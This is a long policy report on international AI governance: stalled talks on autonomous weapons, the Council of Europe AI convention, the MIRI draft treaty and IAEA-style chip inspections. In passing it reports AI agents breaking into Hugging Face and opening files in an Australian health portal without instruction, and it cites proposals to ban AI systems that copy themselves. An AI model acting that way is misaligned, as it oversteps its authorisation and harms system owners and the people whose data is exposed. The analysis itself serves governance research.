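The treaty's supporters had prepared for a vote in the Assembly. When the Assembly convened the second conference, it told the conference's president to report back soon after the closing date and kept the subject on its own agenda. The consensus rule made the United States willing to negotiate, and the prospect of a vote meant that three other states could not make the negotiations fail by blocking consensus.

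The 2008 and 2009 groups added little to the text, but they kept the subject under discussion until an election changed the position of the United States, the world's largest arms exporter. That is an argument for continuing talks that seem to be making no progress. Elections can also reverse such a gain. According to the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat (2026), the treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, but the United States, which had signed it, gave notice in 2019 that it did not intend to join. Russia and India, which abstained in the 2013 vote, have also stayed out. The Assembly can adopt a text by vote when a veto has blocked it elsewhere, but it can't make states ratify the treaty.

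### What separates the cases

The attitude of the states that held the weapons mattered most. Those states supported both treaties that came out of talks run purely by consensus, and neither treaty required them to give up much. Their attitude can change, though, as the American position did on lasers and the arms trade.

If the holders refuse, the other states need a way around their veto. Otherwise, a deadline has little force. The expert group on autonomous weapons had to advise Review Conferences in 2021 and 2026, and the opponents of a treaty lost nothing when those dates passed. Canada's deadline pressed reluctant governments because the others were going to sign in December 1997 with or without them.

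A mandate that names a treaty saves time but does not guarantee that a treaty will follow. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. Those negotiations have never properly begun, in recent years mainly because Pakistan has objected.

None of the current AI mandates does well on these points.

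| Mandate | Deadline | Names a treaty | Way around a veto | Leading states want a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | 2028 | Left open | Only outside the CCW | No |
| Structured dialogue on military AI | None reported | No | A vote in the Assembly | No |
| Global Mechanism on cyber security | None; reviews every five years | No | A vote in the Assembly | Russia does, the US does not |
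| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None for making law | No | A vote in the Assembly | No |

The expert group is furthest along because it has a date and a draft. The structured dialogue is less advanced than the arms trade talks were in 2008, when experts were already discussing whether a treaty was feasible. The panel and the Global Dialogue have a different purpose, so it would be unfair to count the lack of a treaty against them.

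### Has the autonomous weapons group been stalling?

After states decided in November 2026 to continue the talks, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that they had agreed it was sufficient "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). After the 2021 conference, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, said the CCW was being used to "hold the majority of states hostage".

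Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats a claim by the Guardian that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The claim is slightly unfair, since the parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, though it mostly concerns clearing up after fighting.

If the talks were only a way of stalling, the group's texts should not have changed. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* describes the 2023 disputes in detail, which allows a comparison between that year's report and the elements of September 2026.

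| Disputed point | 2023 report | 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | None, after China and Russia opposed the chair's wording | Agreed working definition |
| Human role | "Control", after the group removed the word "human" before it | "Control and human judgment" |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Deleted from the chair's draft | Deleted from the chair's draft |

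The group made progress on two of the three points in two years. On the third, Boulanin notes that the United States and the United Kingdom pushed back hardest in 2023, although both had already adopted such principles for their own armed forces. They argued that the terms had no basis in humanitarian law. So they could accept the principles as national policy but not as an international commitment, and more technical discussion is unlikely to change that.

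The argument that the talks caused delay is stronger when applied to what the treaty's supporters did in the meantime. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), which draws on interviews with diplomats from every UN region, reports that the supporters seem to have widened the discussion in New York while deliberately avoiding a break with a small group of mostly Western states that accept only the CCW as a forum. The CCW talks in Geneva therefore did hold back an alternative, but with the supporters' consent. In the landmine case, by contrast, Canada broke away within months of the disappointing result in the CCW.

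Waiting also gives more armies time to adopt autonomous weapons, and each one that does has something to lose from a ban. On the other hand, decades of visible injuries helped to turn governments against landmines, and Blanchard and Goussac suggest that a lack of public outrage may explain why the first calls to regulate autonomous weapons met with so little urgency. Wider use could eventually cause that outrage, but only after the weapons had done terrible harm.

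### Taking the subject out of Geneva

Supporters of a treaty could follow the example of Canada and Norway, or they could ask the General Assembly to convene a conference that can vote. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which Boulanin interprets as an admission that the CCW should not be a "single point of failure". But their support depended on the resolution describing the expert group as the main forum, so they were not voting to move the talks out of Geneva.

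Abstentions don't count towards a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, so the 70 or so states that openly support negotiations could probably carry a resolution if fewer than half as many voted against it. They could start drafting from the text developed in Geneva, which Blanchard and Goussac recommend as the basis for any kind of instrument, in any forum.

It is harder to predict who would follow. In October 2026 a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). All three have advanced arms industries, so a treaty they joined would bind states with something to give up. But they asked for negotiations within the CCW, which is a smaller step than joining a breakaway process that the United States would probably boycott. The United Kingdom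 did not back the coalition's statement.

The Assembly could repeat the arms trade formula and hold a conference that seeks consensus first, with a vote if that fails. This would give the opponents a reason to attend, because they could still soften the text. But they know the last such process ended in a vote, and might refuse to take part unless the Assembly ruled one out.

### Can a treaty work without the leading powers?

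Diplomats warned that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if the countries developing them did not join, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Supporters of a separate treaty reply that the landmine ban stigmatised landmines and so affected even the states that never joined.

There is a good deal of evidence that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines has influenced even states that have not joined it. More than 50 countries once produced these mines, and Landmine Monitor, a research project of the campaign against mines, now lists about a dozen. Legal trade in them has almost stopped. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its forces are known to have used the mines only once since the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama adopted most of the treaty's rules as American policy everywhere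 except Korea. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that the treaty had changed what even the great powers regarded as acceptable.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and the campaign that produced the treaty also put direct pressure on governments outside it. Modern armies also had other ways to protect a position. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,400 in 2013, but clearance work and the end of several civil wars account for part of the drop.

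The stigma has also proved weak when governments feel threatened. In December 2021 Anews described landmines and cluster munitions as practically outlawed worldwide. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, where it laid mines on a vast scale. In November 2024 President Biden, who had restored Obama's restrictions in 2022, approved a shipment of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty and have since left.

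The landmine treaty probably restrained some states that had not joined it, mostly when they had little need for the weapon. Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise, because armies expect them to become more useful over time and because their use is harder to recognise. A surgeon can often tell that a patient stepped on a mine, but a drone strike may look the same whether an operator or the software chose the target.

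The effect on companies might be greater. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them. The company cited falling orders and the political environment. Makers of autonomous weapons have to tell customers and investors what their products can do, and many of these companies would want to sell to countries that had joined a ban.

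## What would a binding AI treaty add, and what would it take?

A binding treaty on AI would help most where governments have to make private companies do something costly, or where other states need a legal right to check compliance. It would add little to promises that are vague or impossible to monitor. The only binding AI treaty so far leaves out national defence, and in October 2026 it still lacked the ratifications needed to enter into force. Researchers have drafted treaties that would deal directly with the most dangerous systems, but neither the United States nor China has taken one up.

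### What legal obligation changes in practice

A treaty's most immediate effect is on national law. A state that joins one usually has to pass legislation to carry it out, and is in breach if its parliament doesn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two American examples. Congress passed an act in 1998 requiring companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to ban the substances covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A government could pass similar laws after a voluntary pledge, as members of the export-control groups do, but other states couldn't claim it was legally required to.

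Few international rules bind companies directly, without further national legislation. EU regulations such as the AI Act do, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). By contrast, 193 countries support UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, but it does not oblige them to do anything.

A treaty can also make a state accountable for what its companies do. If an American developer's AI agent damages a Japanese network, international law doesn't normally attribute the damage to the United States. But if the United States had promised in a treaty to prevent a certain kind of training or deployment and then let a company go ahead with it, the United States would have broken its own obligation.

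The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states over a breach only if both sides have consented. A treaty can supply that consent in advance. Ukraine, for example, could bring a case against Russia because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, and in March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion. Russia ignored the order, and the Court later decided that the convention did not give it jurisdiction over the invasion itself.

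Treaty negotiators can settle in advance how the parties may respond to cheating or to states that stay out. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, parties stopped importing the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI treaty could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips with countries that stay out.

Finally, a treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a set of political commitments, and President Trump left it in 2018 with a single announcement. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's terms kept the country in until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined within months. However, the delay did not stop Trump's administration from rolling back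 climate rules while the country was still a member.

None of this makes enforcement automatic. *Treaty-Following AI* explores an unusual remedy, in which governments would use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. A government might well want its rivals to use such agents, but it would have to check that the rivals had not secretly switched to others, which is about as hard as detecting any other secret breach.

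### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

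The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) contains three exclusions that matter for security:

- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

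These exclusions cover targeting programs, much intelligence work and most of what a developer does before releasing a model. The convention allows only one reservation, a technical one for federal states, but states had little need for others because they had already excluded so much.

The remaining duties are fairly soft. The convention has no common list of banned uses, and each party only has to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. Parties must set up independent domestic oversight and report to the others within two years of joining, then periodically. They settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, so one state could not take another to court without the other's agreement.

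Even if Australia and the United States had both been parties to the convention when the OpenAI agent opened files in an Australian health portal, it would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. The convention requires parties to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights "as appropriate", which leaves a lot to their judgement, and it sets no deadline.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's copy of 23 October 2026 lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU joined as a single party, so its ratification counts only once despite its 27 member countries. It doesn't count toward the three required from Council members because the EU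 is not a member itself. If the other four ratifications arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The EU took 20 months from signature to ratification, even though it already had a law to implement the convention. During that time it needed the consent of the European Parliament, which voted 455 to 101 in favor, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

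### What others have proposed

Several proposals would cover what the convention leaves out. In 2024 a group at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggested a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. States would first agree on broad aims, such as sharing AI's benefits and reducing its global risks, and write detailed duties into later protocols. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on letting systems copy themselves without human approval. In late November 2026 governments were not close to such an agreement.

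A third group of proposals would limit how powerful AI can become. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would place a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power. The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

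Research published in July 2026 mostly develops these ideas. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a treaty limiting AI should end. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements and finds that many of the measures appear in more than one.

| Text | What it prohibits | Whom it binds | How others check | When it takes effect |
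|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing by name | States, mainly in their public services; not defence | National oversight and reports | After five ratifications; it had one in October 2026 |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Nothing at first; protocols could add bans | States that join each part | Left to the protocols | No negotiations yet |
| Call for red lines | A short list that states still have to agree | States, and companies through national law | Calls for enforcement without designing it | Aimed for agreement by the end of 2026 |
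| MIRI draft | Large training runs and some AI research | States, and through them companies and researchers | Inspectors, chip registers and intelligence | No negotiations yet; chip registers due 120 days after entry into force |
| Finke's plan | Training above a computing limit | NATO members and China in the example | Mostly left to other proposals | A fixed period, then conditions set by a new body |

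The proposals with the strictest limits have the least support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in the conference version of their draft that the political will for it did not yet exist.

### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

The draft goes far beyond anything a working group could do, as an example shows. Suppose a Canadian start-up owns 64 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and wants to train a medical model. The training would take $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, and keep the chips busy for about three months. If Canada joined the agreement, the main articles would apply as follows.

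1. Articles I and II forbid each party to develop superintelligence or let anyone within its jurisdiction do so. Any unauthorised work above the agreement's limits counts as an attempt to build it, so Canada could not excuse the start-up by pointing to its medical purpose. A working group could recommend definitions, but it couldn't make states accept this presumption.
2. Article III creates an Executive Council, initially of the United States and China, with a technical body under it. The body's director can change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Canada would have to follow limits on which it had no vote. A working group can only suggest a new number.
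3. Article IV bans new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The start-up's run falls between that limit and $10^{22}$, so the government has to report it in advance, with all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then have to approve it in writing, and either can refuse. The technical body could ease this for medical work. A working group could design the form but couldn't make the company wait for an answer.
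4. Article V requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that the technical body knows about. The start-up would keep its chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Canada would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A working group could propose a voluntary register, but a secret programme would not appear in it.
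5. Article VI stops production at any AI chip factory that inspectors can't monitor. A working group has nothing comparable.
6. Article VIII restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. A working group could ask researchers for restraint.
7. Article XI sets up a process for disputes, and Article XII provides for "protective actions" against violators. A working group can only publicise a violation and urge the offender to stop.

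Governments could make many of the same promises in a political agreement, and the Cold War examples suggest they might even let in inspectors. But the American government would need legal authority to send Chinese inspectors into a private data centre or make a company move its chips. For the chips, Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. A binding treaty would matter most here, because a political agreement doesn't override a company's property rights.

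However, the draft still has a consensus rule. Under Article III, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and needs consensus for its "proactive" decisions. If approving an inspection counts as one, the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Guizhou. Both countries could still gather information through their own intelligence services.

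The treatment of countries that stay out is legally the weakest part. The parties would refuse to sell them AI chips, which is a fairly ordinary kind of pressure. If sanctions failed, Scher and colleagues envisage escalating to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. But a country that never joined has not consented to sabotage on its territory, and the UN Charter's ban on force prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The coalition would have to claim self-defence or get authorisation from the Security Council, where Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law", though governments that took up either text would presumably hire people with that expertise.

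### Slow treaties and moving definitions

Critics doubt that treaty-making can keep up with AI, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is evidence for their view. Two years after it opened for signature, it had one of the five ratifications it needed to enter into force.

Delay matters particularly for a treaty that sets a fixed limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would be in effect nine times looser after two years of waiting for ratifications. In a little over four years, a model that now takes $10^{24}$ FLOP would take $10^{22}$, and somebody with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without anyone's permission. The estimate is rough, and progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,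 may have cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

The standard solution is to put the details in annexes that the parties can change without ratifying the whole treaty again. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds all parties. Adding controls on a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Such annexes work well for changing numbers but are less useful for covering new subjects. The parties to an AI treaty could quickly lower its training limit, but they might need fresh consent from states to cover a way of reaching similar capabilities without large training runs.

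Changing an annex can also be slow. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls, but the change did not take effect until June 2020. The treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the delay did limited harm. A treaty limiting AI training would have no similar general ban unless states could agree on what counts as superintelligence.

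The MIRI draft avoids this delay by letting one official act at once. But most member states would then have to let the United States and China rewrite their obligations. At the other extreme, an amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. States would probably accept a procedure between the two, like the ozone vote, more readily.

Limits on research are harder to define than limits on computation. A cheaper way to train models, for example, might help a cancer researcher as much as a company trying to build superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check limits on research but leaves open what research would be forbidden. That is reasonable for a paper about verification, but negotiators would have to define the forbidden category.

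Narrow bans are another way to deal with unstable definitions. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon doesn't depend on how much computation was used to train the system, and it wouldn't become outdated as models improved. But such bans work best against deliberate acts. When agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A ban on AI break-ins would have made little difference unless it also required companies to supervise their agents, and governments would then have to define adequate supervision.

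A framework convention, by contrast, starts with broad commitments. This worked well for the ozone layer, where a 1985 convention with few concrete duties led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. It worked less well for the climate. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and binding emissions cuts for richer countries in 1997, but the cuts did not enter into force until 2005. A convention on global AI challenges could follow either course. The risk is that governments sign the broad commitments, which are easy to accept, then claim to have acted and never finish the protocols.

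### Leaving the treaty

States are more willing to join a treaty they can leave, but an easy exit makes its limits less reliable. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a party leave only if all the others agree, if the parties meant to permit withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks one likely case would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the treaty's members.

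Finke compared the exit provisions of nine arms control and environmental agreements. The provisions mostly covered states that wanted to leave early, and none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. An AI treaty would need such conditions because its members would be giving up large economic benefits while it was in force. Companies would have a strong incentive to meet the conditions formally but not in substance, and opponents of AI might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed.

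Finke's solution is a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. The four months are meant to give members time to respond if a rival outside the treaty suddenly obtains enough chips for a frontier training run, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The Council of Europe convention has a similar notice period of three to four months, depending on the date of notice.

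A short notice period for withdrawal could make cheating less attractive. A government that wants to resume training can either do so secretly or announce that it is leaving the treaty. The longer it has to wait after the announcement, the more attractive secrecy becomes. The other parties would much rather have four months' warning than discover the project a year after it started.

### Who would have to join?

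The strongest argument for a treaty is that countries in a race can't safely stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without any control over the rest of the world, might gain a couple of years. Each government can therefore argue, with some justification, that pausing on its own would achieve little.

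This argument supports mutual limits, but it doesn't show that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information, and creating powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task, but most put it lower. A government that believed the risk was 1% might still want a treaty, but probably a less drastic one.

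Supporters often suggest starting with a few states. For a limit on training, the obvious candidates are the United States and China, which are also the hardest to persuade. Other countries have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of the world's AI chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips need. These suppliers could in theory sell only to countries that accept limits, but they are unlikely to use that leverage against Washington because they depend on the United States for their security.

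Taiwan would also need a special arrangement, because it is not a UN member and China would object to it joining as a state. Taiwan accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, an arrangement Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent.

The drafters would also have to decide how many states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The Council of Europe's threshold of five is so low that its convention could enter into force without any country that leads in AI. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by 44 named states, including all the nuclear powers. This protects each of them from being bound while a rival stays free, but it also lets any of them hold up the treaty, which is still not in force thirty years later. An AI treaty that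 named only the United States and China would have fewer potential holdouts, though either country could still block it.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as presidents have often done for trade deals. Both routes require an administration that wants the agreement, and the current one has opposed international control of AI in nearly every forum.

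Scher and colleagues therefore propose building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. Working groups can help with the first stage. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would also fit there, though neither government has described it as a step towards a treaty.

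## What could an international AI agency do that a working group cannot?

An agency could employ technical staff year-round, send them to inspect a site, and publish a finding that the country concerned would have vetoed in a working group. But it would have only the powers that states agreed to give it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for most proposals, was founded in 1957 but did not get its strongest inspection powers until 1997.

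The idea moved up the diplomatic agenda in September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, asked UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They named no thresholds and left the details to later negotiations (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or only publishing test methods.

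Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the call. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Four kinds of agency

Calls for an AI agency refer to at least four kinds of organisation. The simplest is a scientific assessor, such as the UN's scientific panel, which reviews evidence and explains it to governments. The General Assembly could create the panel without a treaty because it doesn't need access to anyone's premises.

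A standard-setter writes rules for national regulators and certifies the countries that apply them. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization of this kind in 2023, modelled partly on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits the national authorities that oversee airlines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would also bar countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips. The Assembly could create a body that issues voluntary standards and ratings. Chip-exporting countries could impose the import penalty without a treaty, because they already license such exports under national law. Obliging a country to accept certification would require a treaty.

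An international AI agency could send inspectors to check whether governments and companies are keeping their promises. Støre compared the institution he wants to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Campaigners for AI "red lines" in 2025 also wanted an independent body to oversee any agreement, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. Inspectors would need each state's consent to enter its territory.

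A joint laboratory would build or study advanced models with pooled money and computing. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford University, is a plan for countries other than the United States and China. It estimates that their existing and planned data centres could probably train frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries. Belfield prefers a partnership led by the US government with allies and companies. Members of a laboratory would learn a lot about frontier models, but they wouldn't learn what a rival was building.

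| Model | Leading proposal | Powers | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessor | The UN panel, already at work | Reviews published evidence | General Assembly resolution |
| Standard-setter | Trager's organisation; Belfield's agency | Sets standards and certifies national regulators | Resolution if voluntary, treaty if compulsory |
| Inspector | The Finnish and Norwegian call | Would check sites, chips or training runs | Treaty, or a separate agreement with each state |
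| Joint laboratory | The Oxford blueprint; Belfield's partnership | Trains and studies models | Contract, or a treaty that commits members to pay |

A founding treaty does not by itself make an agency powerful. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to create this organization. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan are among the founders. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, none of which requires inspectors.

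The General Assembly can go a little further than panels and voluntary standards. In 1987 it asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use, with help from experts whom governments nominate in advance. A team working under this arrangement confirmed in September 2013 that rockets had spread the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. The team could enter only because Syria agreed, and its mandate did not let it say who had fired the rockets. An AI version could investigate an incident such as the breach of the Australian health portal if both governments invited it, but it could not enter a data centre uninvited.

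### How the IAEA got its powers

Nuclear diplomacy also began with something like a working group. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the commission never resolved the disagreement.

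Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to the emerging Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, stresses that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

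President Eisenhower proposed something much smaller to the General Assembly in December 1953. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an agency, which would make it available for power stations, medicine and farming. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so the United States had no monopoly to protect. The agency's statute, a treaty, entered into force in July 1957. Joining did not oblige a country to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. In the 1960s inspectors mostly visited particular reactors, often because the country that had supplied the reactors insisted.

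The main obligation came from a different treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. It required member countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards (the agency's checks) on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's board approved a model agreement for these "full-scope" safeguards in 1971, and Finland brought the first one into force in 1972. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

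Full-scope safeguards had a serious gap, because inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that a country had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted regular inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that it had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at a research centre that the regular inspectors had been visiting. In 1997 the board approved a model for an additional agreement, under which countries provide more information and inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take samples from dust and surfaces. More than 140 countries have brought such an agreement into force. Iran applied one only provisionally, and stopped in 2021.

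The 1997 agreement therefore came 44 years after Eisenhower's speech. Supporters of an AI agency can fairly say that the IAEA was useful long before it had full powers. But each increase in its powers needed new consent from states, and the last one came only after a country had cheated on a large scale.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg.

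1. The country declares the plant and its design. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings and has no hidden route by which someone could remove material.
2. The plant's operator measures everything that enters or leaves, and the country reports the figures to the IAEA. By the end of the year the books show 105 kg.
3. About once a year the operator measures all the material actually in the plant. In this case it finds 104.6 kg.
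4. Inspectors check the count. They weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
5. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so that inspectors don't have to measure an untouched container again.
6. The agency calculates the material unaccounted for, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock:

$$100 + 40 - 35 - 104.6 = 0.4 \text{ kg}$$

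7. Analysts decide whether measurement error could explain the difference. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so a loss of 0.4 kg would not by itself suggest a weapon, though repeated small losses would.
8. If the country can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's 35-member board can find it in breach and refer the matter to the Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency differs most from a working group in the last step, ruling on compliance, because its board can decide by majority. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not stop it. In a group that works by consensus, their opposition would have blocked it.

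Detection did not solve the problem, however. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Similarly, inspectors found in 1992 that plutonium samples from North Korea did not match its declaration. North Korea refused further access, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006, more than a decade after the inspectors had warned other governments.

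### Could inspectors do the same for AI?

Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison works because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. An agency could therefore concentrate on five to ten large companies. He expected the largest training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of today's chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

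Chip records would work much like plutonium accounts. Suppose a country had 100,000 advanced chips in January, imported 40,000 and scrapped 5,000. Inspectors should find 135,000 in December. If they find 133,500, somebody has lost or hidden 1,500. Chips have serial numbers, so measurement error can't explain the gap. If each missing chip performed about $10^{15}$ operations a second, together they could carry out $10^{25}$ operations in eleven weeks, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

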